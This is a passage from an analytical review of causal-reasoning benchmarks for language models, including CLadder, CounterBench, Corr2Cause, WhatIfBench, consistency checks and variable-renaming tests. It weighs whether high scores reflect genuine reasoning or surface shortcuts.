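GPT-4 scores higher here than the 62% it scored in the original tests, perhaps because the mix of question types is different. Model size probably grew over the period too, but release order doesn't reliably indicate size, and GPT-5.6-luna scores below GPT-4.

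### Whether frontier models use the patterns

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the strongest models most likely score well by exploiting surface patterns learned from CLadder data. They give strong evidence that these patterns exist and that models can learn them, but weaker evidence that frontier models use them. Some of their own results by question type count against that last claim.

| Question type | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning |
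|---|---|---|---|
| Collider bias | 100.0 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| Effect on those who had the treatment | 99.0 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| Overall probability of an outcome | 93.8 | 82.8 | 98.9 |
| Explaining away | 92.2 | 97.4 | 98.3 |
| Correlation | 90.4 | 70.5 | 94.2 |
| Effect through an intermediate variable | 81.5 | 79.0 | 93.3 |
| Effect that bypasses the intermediate variable | 81.2 | 80.2 | 89.6 |
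| Which variables to adjust for | 62.2 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| Counterfactual without randomness | 48.6 | 70.1 | 94.0 |

The forest gets every collider question right, because the wording determines the answer. A model that had learned CLadder's wording patterns should do the same, since this is the simplest of them. But GPT-5.5 scores 56.9% without reasoning, and GPT-5.6-sol scores only 69.7% with it. Three of the other models score exactly 50.0%, which is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time. The wording may partly explain these low scores, because "no" is a defensible answer to both versions of a question if the negative version asks whether the correlation *means* that talent does not affect effort. On questions about a treatment's effect on those who received it, the forest scores 99%, while all three models that Clarke and colleagues ran with reasoning score between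 88% and 89%.

The forest does no better than chance on counterfactuals without randomness (bottom of the table), while GPT-5.5 with reasoning gets 94%. A large network could have found subtler patterns than the forest's inputs allow, but nobody has shown what those patterns would be.

Reasoning also raises each model's score, by about 15 points for GPT-5.2, 13 for GPT-5.5 and 9 for GPT-5.6-sol. Exposure to CLadder during training can't explain these gains by itself, because a model has presumably seen the same training data whether or not it reasons before answering. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scores between 94.1% and 95.2% on all four parts of the published data, including the "hard" part, where the effects are in the opposite direction from those in the "easy" part. A model that based its answers on the stories alone would do well on one of those two parts and badly on the other.

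Clarke and colleagues removed one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from questions about the overall probability of an outcome and ran GPT-5.2 a hundred times on each version. On one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" cut accuracy from 100% to about zero. On another question, almost identical except for the variable names, accuracy started at 8%, and many single deletions raised it to nearly 100%. A sound calculation would not produce such swings. The experiment appears to have used GPT-5.2 without reasoning, so the results describe only that setting. The model gets 74.9% of such questions right without reasoning, compared with 99.1% when it reasons.

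A model can score 87% on CLadder without causal reasoning, so an overall score in the nineties is weak evidence of it. The high scores on counterfactuals without randomness are better evidence, because the known shortcuts fail on those questions.

### Deleting what a solver needs

Clarke and colleagues also removed the background conditions, the description of the graph, or both from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by 0.6 to 4.2 points. The questions have no unique answer without that information, so the researchers infer that the models were not doing formal causal reasoning even on the complete questions.

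But readers can infer much of the graph from the rest of the text. Suppose somebody deletes the three arrows from the school question and leaves the share of keen pupils and the pass rates for each combination of keenness and tutoring. Anyone who knows what schools are like can put the arrows back, and the breakdown by keenness is a strong hint to average over it. Statisticians do much the same with real data, which never come with a graph. A small loss of accuracy could therefore mean either that the model reasons causally and fills in the missing assumptions itself or that it never used the graph.

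The harsher deletions removed the first probability, the second, or all of them. Accuracy dropped further but stayed at roughly 61% to 71%. Clarke and colleagues expected a real reasoner to fall to chance (50%), which is too strict for questions that force a yes or no answer.

Take a question that gives two pass rates and asks whether the second is higher, and delete the first. If the second is 0.9, the missing one is probably lower, so "yes" is a good bet. If each rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and p is the one that remains, the better guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). The average of this over all values of p is

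∫₀¹ max(p, 1 − p) dp = 3/4

A perfect reasoner would therefore get 75% on such questions with half of the essential information removed, though CLadder doesn't draw its probabilities this evenly, so the real figure will differ. Even with every number removed, the story can still suggest an answer. Someone who has to answer yes or no to whether smoking raises the chance of lung disease will say yes, and will usually be right if the question is based on an ordinary story, as Clarke and colleagues' questions are.

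A variant of the experiment could separate the two explanations by deleting the numbers from questions whose effects contradict common knowledge. A model that guesses from general knowledge should then score below 50%, while a model that relies on the program's phrasing should stay above 50%.

The deletions do show that 50% is the wrong baseline for CLadder. If a model solves a share r of the questions and guesses the rest with accuracy g, its score is r + (1 − r)g. A model that scores 94% therefore solves 88% of the questions if half its guesses are right, but only 83% if 65% are.

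### Chance scores on CounterBench

Finally, Clarke and colleagues argue that high scores on CLadder do not carry over to a similar test. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 counterfactual questions about chains of five to nine events with invented names. Half of the answers are yes and half are no, so guessing would score about 50%. The commercial models in Clarke and colleagues' study, including some that score above 90% on CLadder, scored between 48.6% and 52.2% on CounterBench.

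One question is about nine invented events. Nuv causes Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog happens only if Druk doesn't, and it leads to Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk is enough for Zimb, which leads to Yurd and then to Wrox. The task is to determine whether Wrox would happen without Nuv and Splee.

In Chen and colleagues' example, without Nuv there is no Druk. The absence of Druk causes Plog, then Skrim, Zimb, Yurd and Wrox, so the correct answer is yes. The model answered "No" when given a plain prompt. With CausalCoT, it wrote out the steps but wrongly concluded that there would be no Plog without Druk, and again answered no. It answered yes only with the researchers' own structured prompt.

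Scores depend heavily on the prompt. GPT-4o got 52.8% with the plain prompt, 75.8% with CausalCoT and 89.4% with the structured prompt. Clarke and colleagues told the commercial models to answer in one word, and GPT-4o got 52.2%, almost the same as its score with the plain prompt. A model that doesn't reason before it answers can't work through a question in a one-word reply. In Chen and colleagues' tests, some models gave the same reply to every question of a given type, which results in a score of exactly 50% on a balanced set and reveals little about how well the model could do if it were able to work through the questions.

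This does not explain GPT-5.5's score of 50.3%, because it used medium reasoning and so could presumably do its working before the one-word reply. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports 83.57% for GPT-5.5 on CounterBench, and between 76.7% and 85.7% for six frontier models, but doesn't specify the prompt. Sampling error in Clarke and colleagues' figures is about 3 points, too little to account for the 33-point gap. With reasoning, GPT-5.5 gets 94.0% on CLadder's counterfactuals without randomness, which are shorter questions of the same kind, and 94.1% on the part of CLadder with invented names. Its low score is therefore more likely to come from some detail of the prompt or scoring than from an inability to follow nine events. Checking this would require running both set-ups side by side.

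Chen and colleagues also define one type of question so that the observed fact belongs to the counterfactual world, whereas the three steps for working out Ana's case start from what happened in the actual one. In an example from their structured prompt, pexu causes kraz, pexu without kraz causes hwax, and hwax causes rukz. The question states that hwax has occurred and asks whether rukz would occur without kraz. In the actual world, pexu always causes kraz, so hwax can never occur and the observation contradicts the rules. The expected answer, yes, makes sense only if hwax occurs after someone has removed kraz. Worked examples in a prompt show such conventions along with the method, so part of the gain from structured prompting may come from learning what the questions mean. The two doctoral students who averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 also had practice examples and guidelines.

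The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. The four open models had all scored at chance there, but after fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder examples they scored between 59.2% and 71.5%. CounterBench evidently has its own surface patterns. When all the links in a chain are positive and joined by "and", removing a cause can only prevent later events, so a "yes" usually requires an "or" or a "not" somewhere, and the forest's inputs include both words. The fine-tuning results also weaken the claim that frontier models have learned CLadder's patterns, because if they had learned the same things as the fine-tuned models, they should have beaten chance on CounterBench too.

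### From correlations back to causes

CLadder supplies the causal graph, and the task is to work out what follows from it. Each question in Corr2Cause, another question set by Jin and colleagues, instead lists which variables correlate and which are independent, to test whether the model can tell if some causal claim must be true.

*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) describes how one question set is built. A program lists every possible graph for a small number of variables, works out the independencies each graph implies, and groups the graphs that imply the same ones. A claim counts as true only if it holds in every graph in the group. The method assumes that the data contain exactly the independencies the graph implies.

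In the school example, keenness, tutoring and passing all correlate, and each pair remains dependent when the third variable is held fixed. Six graphs fit these facts, one for each possible causal order of the three variables. In some of them passing causes tutoring, so "tutoring directly causes passing" counts as false. If keenness and tutoring were independent but both correlated with passing, only keenness → passing ← tutoring would fit, and the same claim would count as true. The questions therefore test whether a model recognises how much the observations leave open, which is the limit described by the causal hierarchy theorem.

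Since most claims fail in at least one graph, about 85% of the answers are "false", and a model that always says "false" gets about 85% accuracy. Researchers report the F1 score instead, which is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of the model's "true" verdicts that are correct and recall is the share of true claims that it finds. On a scale of 0 to 100, random answers get 20.4. GPT-4 got 29.1.

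Fine-tuned models did well on the original questions but much worse when the testers reworded them. A fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, scored 94.7 on the original questions and 55.5 on paraphrased ones. A fine-tuned GPT-3 fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when the testers changed the variable names. These drops are more direct evidence of shortcuts than the deletions in CLadder, because paraphrasing a question doesn't change its correct answer or remove any information.

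Without fine-tuning, reasoning models did better than GPT-4. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar got F1 scores of 66.3 from OpenAI's o3-mini and 64.6 from the full DeepSeek-R1, but their prompt named a standard algorithm for the task and listed its steps, so the comparison with GPT-4 is not quite fair. When they gave each of the four steps its own prompt, the scores rose to 83.8 and 79.8. The steps are to remove the links between independent variables, find the colliders, work out the direction of as many other links as possible, and check the claim. Both models were almost perfect on the first two steps. They scored 84 and 80 on the last, partly because each step uses the previous step's output, including any mistakes. These results are for the original wording, so they don't show whether reasoning models would still do well on the paraphrases that RoBERTa failed on.

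### Questions with no computed answer

Most what-if questions people ask come without equations or lists of independencies. Wang and colleagues collected 220 of them from sites such as Quora, Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and *xkcd*'s "What If" for a test called WhatIfBench. The questions cover science and technology, history and society, and mixtures of the two. One is what would have happened if American women had flown as combat pilots in the Second World War. No program can compute the answer, so they score the explanation.

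Each answer gets two scores, which are averaged. For the first, a language model breaks the answer into claims and links and judges whether the text clearly supports each causal link. For the second, it marks the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer sticks to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six frontier models, at 64.62%, followed by Claude-Opus-4.7 at 59.11%. The lowest of the six scored 51.99%, and four smaller models scored between 40.80% and 44.36%.

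GPT-5.4 was the only judge, and the winning model comes from the same company, so the scores could be biased in its favour. When Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude-Sonnet-5, the ranking stayed the same and the scores changed by 0.63 points on average. The scores also correlated with those of human judges at 0.83, compared with 0.94 between the human judges.

What GPT-5.5's score of 64.62% measures is less clear. The first part of the scoring checks whether an answer states a causal link clearly, so a clearly stated but false link can pass. The second part is strict by design, and the judge must pick the lower mark whenever it is unsure. In the researchers' worked example, an answer about women pilots got 5 out of 10 overall. Its lowest mark, a 3, was for explaining what earlier change would have led the United States to allow them into combat, which the question does not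 obviously ask for. The score is therefore not the share of questions that GPT-5.5 got right, and without marks for answers by human experts it is hard to say how much higher a model could score.

The six models' ranking on WhatIfBench closely matches their ranking on a general index of AI ability, with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.37 for CounterBench. WhatIfBench may therefore measure broad knowledge and good exposition as much as causal reasoning, although six models is a very small sample.

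The faults in the weaker answers are more informative about consistency. Among answers that scored below 60, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported step between cause and effect, which affected 49% of GPT-5.5's answers and 60% to 70% of the other five models'. Weak answers also drifted from the premise, in 14.5% of cases for GPT-5.5 and 30% to 39% for the other models. An answer would have this fault if, for example, it supposed that smartphones never caught on and then relied on people having them.

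## Tests that check a model's answers against each other

CLadder, CounterBench and similar question sets score each answer separately. If a model gets one answer in five wrong, its score does not show whether the errors all come from one misunderstanding of the situation or are unrelated. To find out, researchers ask several questions about the same situation and compare the answers.

### Necessity and sufficiency

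Many of these tests combine the probability of necessity, which is about 0.32 for a tutored pupil at the school who passed, with a second number, the probability of sufficiency. This one applies to pupils who went without tutoring and failed, and it is the chance that tutoring would have got them through. If tutoring never turns a pass into a fail, González and Nori calculate it as

(P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) − P(Y=1)) / P(X=0, Y=0)

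The pass rate is 0.40 and would be 0.50 if every pupil were tutored. The proportion of pupils who were untutored and failed is 0.41. The probability of sufficiency is therefore (0.50 − 0.40)/0.41, or about 0.24.

Together, these two numbers determine a third, the share of all pupils who would pass with tutoring and fail without it. Maasch and colleagues give the formula, which weights each probability by the share of pupils it applies to:

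0.31 × 0.32 + 0.41 × 0.24 ≈ 0.2

If tutoring never hurts, this share equals the effect of tutoring. If a model answers 0.32 and 0.24 but gives 0.3 for the effect, its answers contradict each other.

Researchers can ask a model for these probabilities directly, as *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) did. GPT-4 did best, with an accuracy of 14.5% on necessity and 12.6% on sufficiency. But a model can fail such a question because it doesn't know the formula or makes an arithmetic mistake. Researchers can instead ask simple yes/no questions about many individual cases and calculate the probabilities from the answers.

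### The divisibility test

González and Nori did this with the whole numbers from 1 to 400, treating divisibility by 3 as the cause and divisibility by 6 as the effect. For each number, a model answered whether it was divisible by 6, and whether it would be if its divisibility by 3 were reversed. None of the 66 multiples of 6 would still be divisible by 6 if it were not divisible by 3, so the true probability of necessity is 1. Of the 267 numbers not divisible by 3, 134 are even and would be divisible by 6 if they were divisible by 3, so the true probability of sufficiency is 0.50. GPT-4's answers implied probabilities of 0.984 for necessity and 0.505 for sufficiency.

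Older models did worse. On the numbers from 1 to 50, GPT-3.5-turbo made almost no errors on the plain question but got more than 25% of its counterfactual answers wrong. González and Nori also tried two harder problems, one about whether three numbers have an even sum and one about sharing out candy, and even GPT-4's implied probabilities did not match the true ones. On the sum problem, GPT-2 happened to get the probability of necessity right but the probability of sufficiency wrong, so a single match is poor evidence of reasoning.

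It might seem simpler to count the wrong counterfactual answers. González and Nori object that a low error rate can hide a badly wrong view of what is necessary for what. Suppose a model wrongly answers, for a share e of the multiples of 3, that they would be divisible by 6 even if they were not divisible by 3. Multiples of 6 make up 16.5% of the numbers, so the implied probability of necessity is

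(0.165 − e) / 0.165

An error rate of 5% lowers the implied probability from 1 to 0.70, and an error rate of 20% lowers it to −0.21. González and Nori found similar results when they added random errors to the true answers. The implied probability fell to between 0.5 and 0.9 with 5% errors, and below zero with 20%.

A negative probability reveals a contradiction in the model's answers without an answer key. It means that, according to those answers, more numbers would be divisible by 6 if none were divisible by 3, which is impossible. However, the implied probability also depends partly on the problem, because a given error rate changes it more when the effect is rarer. It would be less sensitive to errors if half of the numbers were multiples of 6.

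### Scoring both answers for the same case

Probabilities of this kind are averages, so errors on individual cases can cancel out. Suppose four tutored pupils all passed, and an examiner knows whether each would have passed without tutoring. Two language models get the school's rules and each pupil's details, and have to work out the pupil's results with and without tutoring. Each cell of the table gives the actual result first, then the result without tutoring.

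| Pupil | Truth | Did the pupil need tutoring? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | pass, fail | yes | fail (wrong), pass (wrong) | fail (wrong), fail |
| Chloe | pass, pass | no | fail (wrong), fail (wrong) | fail (wrong), pass |
| Dev | pass, fail | yes | pass, fail | pass, pass (wrong) |
| Ella | pass, pass | no | pass, pass | pass, fail (wrong) |

As in the earlier example of a hundred pupils, both models get half of the facts and half of the counterfactuals wrong, but only model A ever gets both right for the same pupil. The probability of necessity doesn't distinguish the models either. Both imply the correct value, 0.5, because in each model two pupils pass and one of them needs tutoring to do so.

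The necessity inconsistency rate of Hüyük and colleagues distinguishes the two. It is the share of cases that a model's answers put in the wrong one of three classes: the cause was necessary, the cause was not necessary, or the question does not apply because the cause or the effect was absent. The rate is 0.5 for model A and 1 for model B. The sufficiency inconsistency rate works the same way, except that the question applies only when the cause and the effect were both absent.

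In cases like these four, where both answers matter, the pattern of errors affects how many cases a model misjudges. Suppose 10% of a model's factual answers and 10% of its counterfactual answers are wrong. If the errors fall on the same cases, the model misjudges 10% of them. If the errors are independent, it misjudges 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the model instead gets every fact right and 20% of the counterfactuals wrong, its average error is still 10%, but it misjudges 20%. Hüyük and colleagues simulated all three patterns, and the model whose errors coincided had the lowest inconsistency rates, sometimes even when compared with models that had a much lower average error.

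These rates are harder to compare between problems. The model does not have to work out whether the cause was present, so every case without the cause automatically counts as correct for necessity. If only 5% of pupils took tutoring, a model that got every answer wrong would have a necessity inconsistency rate of 0.05.

Neither rate covers cases where the cause may have prevented the effect, such as a tutored pupil who failed but would have passed without the tutoring. Hüyük and colleagues add two rates for these cases, absent necessity and absent sufficiency, and average all four. They also train models on this average. Their method works only with yes/no causes and effects, so a cause such as hours of tutoring would need a cut-off.

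### School arithmetic with altered facts

Writing suitable pairs of questions by hand is slow, so Xu and colleagues generate them from GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems. They treat a short Python program that solves a problem as a structural causal model, since each line computes one quantity from others. They choose one quantity as the cause and the final answer as the effect, and turn both into yes/no conditions. To get the correct counterfactual answer, they override the cause so that its condition flips and run the program again.

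Suppose a farmer has 20 eggs, eats 5, bakes with 5 and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. One question could be whether the farmer earns at least 15 dollars, and the paired question could be whether the farmer still would at 1 dollar each. The correct answers are yes and no, so the higher price was necessary to earn that much.

On 50 such problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 came closest to zero on both inconsistency rates. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models came next, followed by two small Phi models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst. GPT-4 had a near-perfect result on divisibility by 6, but its training text must have covered that topic many times, so that result alone would overstate how consistently it reasons.

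With only fifty problems, a model whose true rate was 10% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the order of neighbouring models in the ranking means little. The questions may also contain mistakes. When Xu and colleagues checked a sample of their ordinary counterfactual questions by hand, about 7% were unclear or had the wrong answer. If the yes/no versions have similar flaws, even a perfect reasoner would not score zero.

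### Effects composed from their parts

Maasch and colleagues check whether a model's answers about an effect contradict its answers about the steps that produce it. Under their criterion, compositional consistency, a model's answers should give the same result for any two ways of building up a causal quantity that are equal in theory.

Take a version of the school that assigns tutoring by lottery. Tutoring affects the exam only by getting pupils to do their homework, so the graph is tutoring → homework → pass. 90% of tutored pupils do their homework, compared with 40% of the others, so the effect of the first step is 0.5. Of the pupils who do their homework, 70% pass, compared with 30% of those who don't, so the effect of the second step is 0.4. The whole effect should be the product:

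0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

The direct calculation gives the same result. With everyone tutored, the pass rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. With nobody tutored, it is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46, a difference of 0.2. A model that gets both steps right but puts the whole effect at 0.3 has not combined them correctly.

Maasch and colleagues prove that the probability of necessity and sufficiency multiplies in this way even when each step contains several paths, provided that all the influence passes through a single variable between one step and the next. Their proof also assumes that the cause never prevents the effect and that there are no hidden confounders. If tutoring also directly affected exam results, say by calming pupils' nerves, the product would no longer match the overall probability.

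The test is a puzzle about a party with eight guests. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least 7 candies, Ara is happy if Xinyu is happy or if he gets at least 7 himself, and so on down to Yasmin. Every route by which Xinyu's happiness can influence Yasmin's passes through Celine and then Daphne. This gives four estimates of the same number: the effect of Xinyu on Yasmin estimated directly, and the product of the effects along the way when the route is split at Celine, at Daphne, or at both.

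The models answered yes/no questions about who would be happy under given candy counts, with and without an added assumption such as "Xinyu is happy regardless". Maasch and colleagues calculated 1,000 estimates of each quantity from the replies. They counted a quantity as correct if at least 90% of the estimates were within 10% of the true value, and used the same margin to compare a model's estimates with each other.

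Of the seven models, only o1 was both correct and consistent. The other six were Phi-3-Mini, GPT-4o and four versions of Llama. None of their direct estimates for Xinyu and Yasmin was within the margin, and most of these models were also wrong about the parts.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4o failed almost everywhere. When the prompt included two worked examples, its composed estimates were within 10% of the truth more than 95% of the time on average, but its direct estimate still never was. It would therefore have scored highly on a test that asked only about neighbouring guests, despite scoring zero on the direct question about Xinyu and Yasmin. Maasch and colleagues compare it to a student who passes a quiz from memory but doesn't recognise the same problem in another form.

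They also read some of the replies. GPT-4o sometimes left out one of the people a guest's happiness depended on, drew a conclusion that did not follow, or stopped partway along the chain and ignored the remaining guests. Some of the Llama models' errors came from poor arithmetic.

For every model except o1, errors generally grew with the number of guests between cause and effect. For GPT-4o with worked examples, the average error was more than ten times as large with six guests in between as with three. One reason is that errors accumulate, so a model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets six in a row right only 74% of the time. The measure also exaggerates the trend. Maasch and colleagues measure error relative to the true value, and effects get smaller as they multiply along a chain, so an error of 0.02 is 4% of an effect of 0.5 but 10% of an effect of 0.2.

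A model can fail the multiplication test even if it makes the same mistake everywhere. If it doubled every effect in the homework example, it would give 1.0 and 0.8 for the two steps, which multiply to 0.8, but 0.4 for the overall effect. But the test cannot catch the most familiar causal mistake, treating an observed difference as a causal effect. In graphs of this kind, nothing confounds the pairs being compared, so the observed difference always equals the effect, and a model that makes this mistake still gets every number right.

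### Models from 2026

Nobody seems to have published inconsistency rates or compositional results for models released in 2026, although Maasch and colleagues have released a program that generates new tasks. The closest thing to an update is *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), which compared seven current models' answers with one another, using a different rule that does involve confounding. Other researchers have proposed related checks, including double counterfactual consistency (*Better Think Thrice*, 2026) and causal epistemic consistency (*Nuance Matters*).

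In one of Potash's questions, a lab charged 500 batteries either slowly or fast, and the technicians chose slow charging mostly for batteries from a newer production line. Of the slowly charged batteries, 59.8% kept most of their capacity. Because batteries from the newer line last longer anyway, the figure would have been 52.6% if the lab had charged every battery slowly. Each model gave its own estimate of this second figure. In separate conversations, it also gave the share of batteries from each line and the success rate for each combination of line and charging speed. Averaging the success rates for slow charging, weighted by each line's share of the batteries as in the tutoring example, should reproduce the model's direct estimate.

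It did in 68 of 70 comparisons. The two exceptions came from DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3, on a single question with these counts:

| Production line | Charging | Kept capacity | Lost capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | slow | 110 | 29 |
| Older | fast | 3 | 20 |
| Newer | slow | 22 | 35 |
| Newer | fast | 36 | 45 |

DeepSeek answered that the success rate would be 0.6735 if every battery were charged slowly. This is 132/196, the rate among batteries that the technicians actually charged slowly. GLM made the same mistake for fast charging, answering 0.375 (39/104). Both models had every component right, and those components imply 0.605 for slow charging and 0.275 for fast charging. An accuracy score would record two wrong answers. Comparing the answers with the components also shows that the models had read the table correctly and missed only the last step, averaging over the production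 lines. Each model was able to do this step, because it did so correctly for the other charging speed.

There were only five causal questions, each with two comparisons, and the prompt gave all the numbers. Potash found larger gaps when the models had to infer a hidden fact from evidence, such as whether a news source is careful, given its past reports. These questions are about association, not intervention. The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the answers implied by their components by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the widest gap, roughly 9 points for probabilities near 50%.

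Some of this disagreement is noise. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM had the same average gap, and their gaps varied about equally across Potash's three wordings of the questions. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so averaging several answers would remove much of the disagreement, whereas Gemini's scattered around other values. A model that answers somewhat randomly will also disagree with itself, so only the part of a gap that persists across wordings is good evidence of conflicting beliefs. The tests on 50 arithmetic problems and the two battery slips don't show whether the disagreement is random or persistent.

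For every model, pairs of estimates that differed widely were also further from the truth, typically by a factor of two to five. This is partly because two very different estimates of one quantity cannot both be right, but the gap does not show which one is wrong. When Gemini's two estimates differed widely, the one built from components was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Claude Haiku.

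### Checks without an answer key

Potash's comparison and Maasch and colleagues' comparison of a whole effect with its parts do not require correct answers, so such checks could work on questions with no known answer, such as what a new tax would do to prices. Inconsistency rates cannot be calculated for these questions because they require knowing both true outcomes in every case.

But all of these checks need a causal graph. González and Nori list this as a limitation of their method, and it also applies to checks that don't use an answer key. To use the product rule, someone has to know that tutoring affects the exam only through homework, and to average over the production lines, someone has to know that the line influenced the choice of charging. Economists may disagree about the graph for the tax, so a model's answers might break a rule that follows from one economist's graph but be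 consistent with another's.

Some constraints hold under any causal graph. At the original school, 31% of pupils were tutored and passed, and another 19% were tutored and failed. These pupils would have the same results if the school tutored everyone, so the pass rate with everyone tutored must be between 0.31 and 0.81. If a model answers 0.2, its answer contradicts the table under any assumption about keenness.

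The correct answer of 0.5 is within these limits, but so is 0.62, the rate among pupils who took tutoring. The observed rate always satisfies the constraint, because there is always some causal model in which observing tutoring and assigning it give the same rate. Detecting a language model that confuses the two therefore requires at least some knowledge of the causal graph.

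## Tests that rename variables or contradict common knowledge

Researchers can test a model by asking the same question twice and changing only the variable names. If the question states the causal graph and all the probabilities, the names don't affect the calculation, so a model that works from the stated structure should give the same answer both times. Different answers would suggest that the model relies partly on recall.

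Passing a renaming test doesn't prove causal reasoning, since some shortcuts also ignore names. A model that answers CLadder questions by comparing the first two probabilities in the text would pass. Failing is informative only if the renamed question still contains everything needed to answer it, which can be hard to ensure.

### Caliper

Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, ran the test on fourteen models with between 3.8 billion and about a trillion parameters. They took 1,500 CLadder questions with ordinary variable names, 500 from each of Pearl's three levels. A program replaced the names with placeholders, so that smoking became X1 and cancer became X2, and left the numbers and other words unchanged. The models had to answer without written reasoning. Yu and Zhou compared the probabilities each model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word.

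| Models and questions | Accuracy with ordinary names (%) | Accuracy with placeholders (%) | Renaming gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, association | 50.8 | 51.2 | −0.4 |
| Five small models, intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| Five small models, counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 | 2.7 |
| Nine larger models, intervention | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |

With placeholders, all five small models (3.8 to 14 billion parameters) scored between 6 and 10 points lower on intervention questions. Their average drop was largest, at 10.7 points, on questions about the average effect of an intervention, such as whether smoking raises the chance of cancer. The change also depended on the story, with the models' scores falling 21.3 points on stories about vaccines and 12.1 on stories about smoking, but rising 8.8 on stories about water.

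Yu and Zhou then renamed the variables in CLadder questions that already used invented words. The average gap on intervention questions was close to zero, and no model's gap was larger than 2.1 points. They conclude that the models' scores mostly reflect remembered associations between familiar words, as the recall account predicts.

However, many of these models scored near chance before any renaming. A model that gets 50.8% of association questions right can drop only 0.8 points before it reaches chance. So the missing gap on those questions can't rule out that renaming makes questions harder in general, although Yu and Zhou say it does. The results with invented words have the same problem. On intervention questions, Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no", Mistral-7B answered "yes" 92% of the time, and the other three models scored near chance. The low scores fit the recall account, but the vanishing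 gap adds little further evidence for it.

This floor doesn't explain the whole pattern. On counterfactual questions without randomness, the small models started at 60.6% and lost 2.8 points, about a quarter of their margin above chance. On questions about average effects, they started at 72.0% and lost about half of their margin. So familiar names seem to help most on questions where a remembered fact would be most useful.

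### What the renamed questions leave out

A more serious problem is that the questions Yu and Zhou print as examples don't describe the causal graph. In one, 30% of patients not assigned a drug treatment have freckles, compared with 29% of those assigned it. Of the unassigned patients, 18% take all their assigned drugs, compared with 59% of the assigned patients. The question is whether taking the drugs increases the chance of freckles.

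The story suggests a graph in which assignment affects freckles only by getting patients to take drugs. Dividing one difference by the other then gives the effect of taking them:

(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) ≈ −0.02

The answer is no. In the printed renamed version, the percentages for freckles refer to X3, but the question asks about the chance of X2, so the numbers no longer connect to the question. In another example, the question changes "drinking coffee" to "X2 coffee", but the sentence with the numbers still says "drink coffee". Even a flawless renaming would remove the hint that assignment works only through the drugs, because only the original names in the printed question provide it.

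Yu and Zhou picked the three printed examples because one model's confidence fell furthest on them, so the examples may be worse than most. They admit that some renamed questions are slightly ungrammatical, and argue that this can't be the main cause of the gap, partly because the gap disappears on invented words. But scores on invented words were near chance, so they couldn't have fallen much for any reason. If the models saw the questions as printed, part of the 7.6 points comes from missing information, and I expect a careful human reader would lose some accuracy too.

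### Larger models and reasoning models

Among the nine larger models, which have at least 70 billion parameters, gaps on intervention questions ranged from −0.8 points for Hermes-3-405B to 10.2 for DeepSeek-V3, with no clear trend by size. Yu and Zhou conclude that scaling does not close the gap. With 500 questions per model, each gap has a standard error of about 2 points, so many of the differences between models could be noise.

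The two groups differ more when the drop is measured as a share of each group's margin above chance. The small models lost 7.6 of their 11.8 points, or nearly two thirds, while the larger ones lost 6.7 of 14.2, or just under half. Neither group did well, and all of these models had to answer without working anything out.

Models that reason before answering seem to depend less on names. Yu and Zhou tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base as DeepSeek-V3, and found a gap of 3.2 points, though about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compared everyday with abstract content in questions about colliders and found that Gemini-2.5-pro responded almost identically to both, while the smaller Gemini-2.5-flash-lite became much steadier when it wrote out its reasoning.

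Adding five solved questions to the prompt also cut the small models' average gap from 7.0 to 1.4 points, but mostly because several models got worse at the original questions. The exception was Qwen2.5-14B, which got 72.2% of the renamed questions right with examples, compared with 64.0% of the originals without them, so its earlier score on renamed questions understated its ability.

*Vernier* (Yu, 2026) examines what goes wrong inside a model when a question's variables are renamed. Yu fine-tuned models on 1,500 CLadder questions in both original and renamed form. In several Qwen and Llama models, the gap between the two forms closed because answers to renamed questions improved, though the method worked less well on Phi-3 and Gemma. Copying a model's internal state from one version of a question to the other at the point of answering could also transfer the answer. Yu infers that the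 renamed question still gives the model the information it needs, but that the model uses it differently. As Yu acknowledges, closing the gap doesn't prove causal understanding. Training on CLadder also teaches models the patterns in its numbers, which work equally well with placeholder names.

### Masking every noun

Yu and Zhou report much larger gaps on two multiple-choice tests, CRASS and e-CARE. CRASS has questions about what would have happened in everyday situations if something had been different, and e-CARE has questions about plausible causes and effects. The larger models' accuracy fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE.

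These tests have no list of causal variables, so the program replaced every noun with a placeholder. Suppose a question asks whether a glass broke or bounced when someone dropped it on a stone floor. After masking, someone dropped an X1 on an X2 X3, and X1 could just as well be a rubber ball. Readers need to know about glass to answer the original question, because it doesn't state a causal structure from which they could work out the answer. Masking removes "glass", the only word that shows which knowledge they need.

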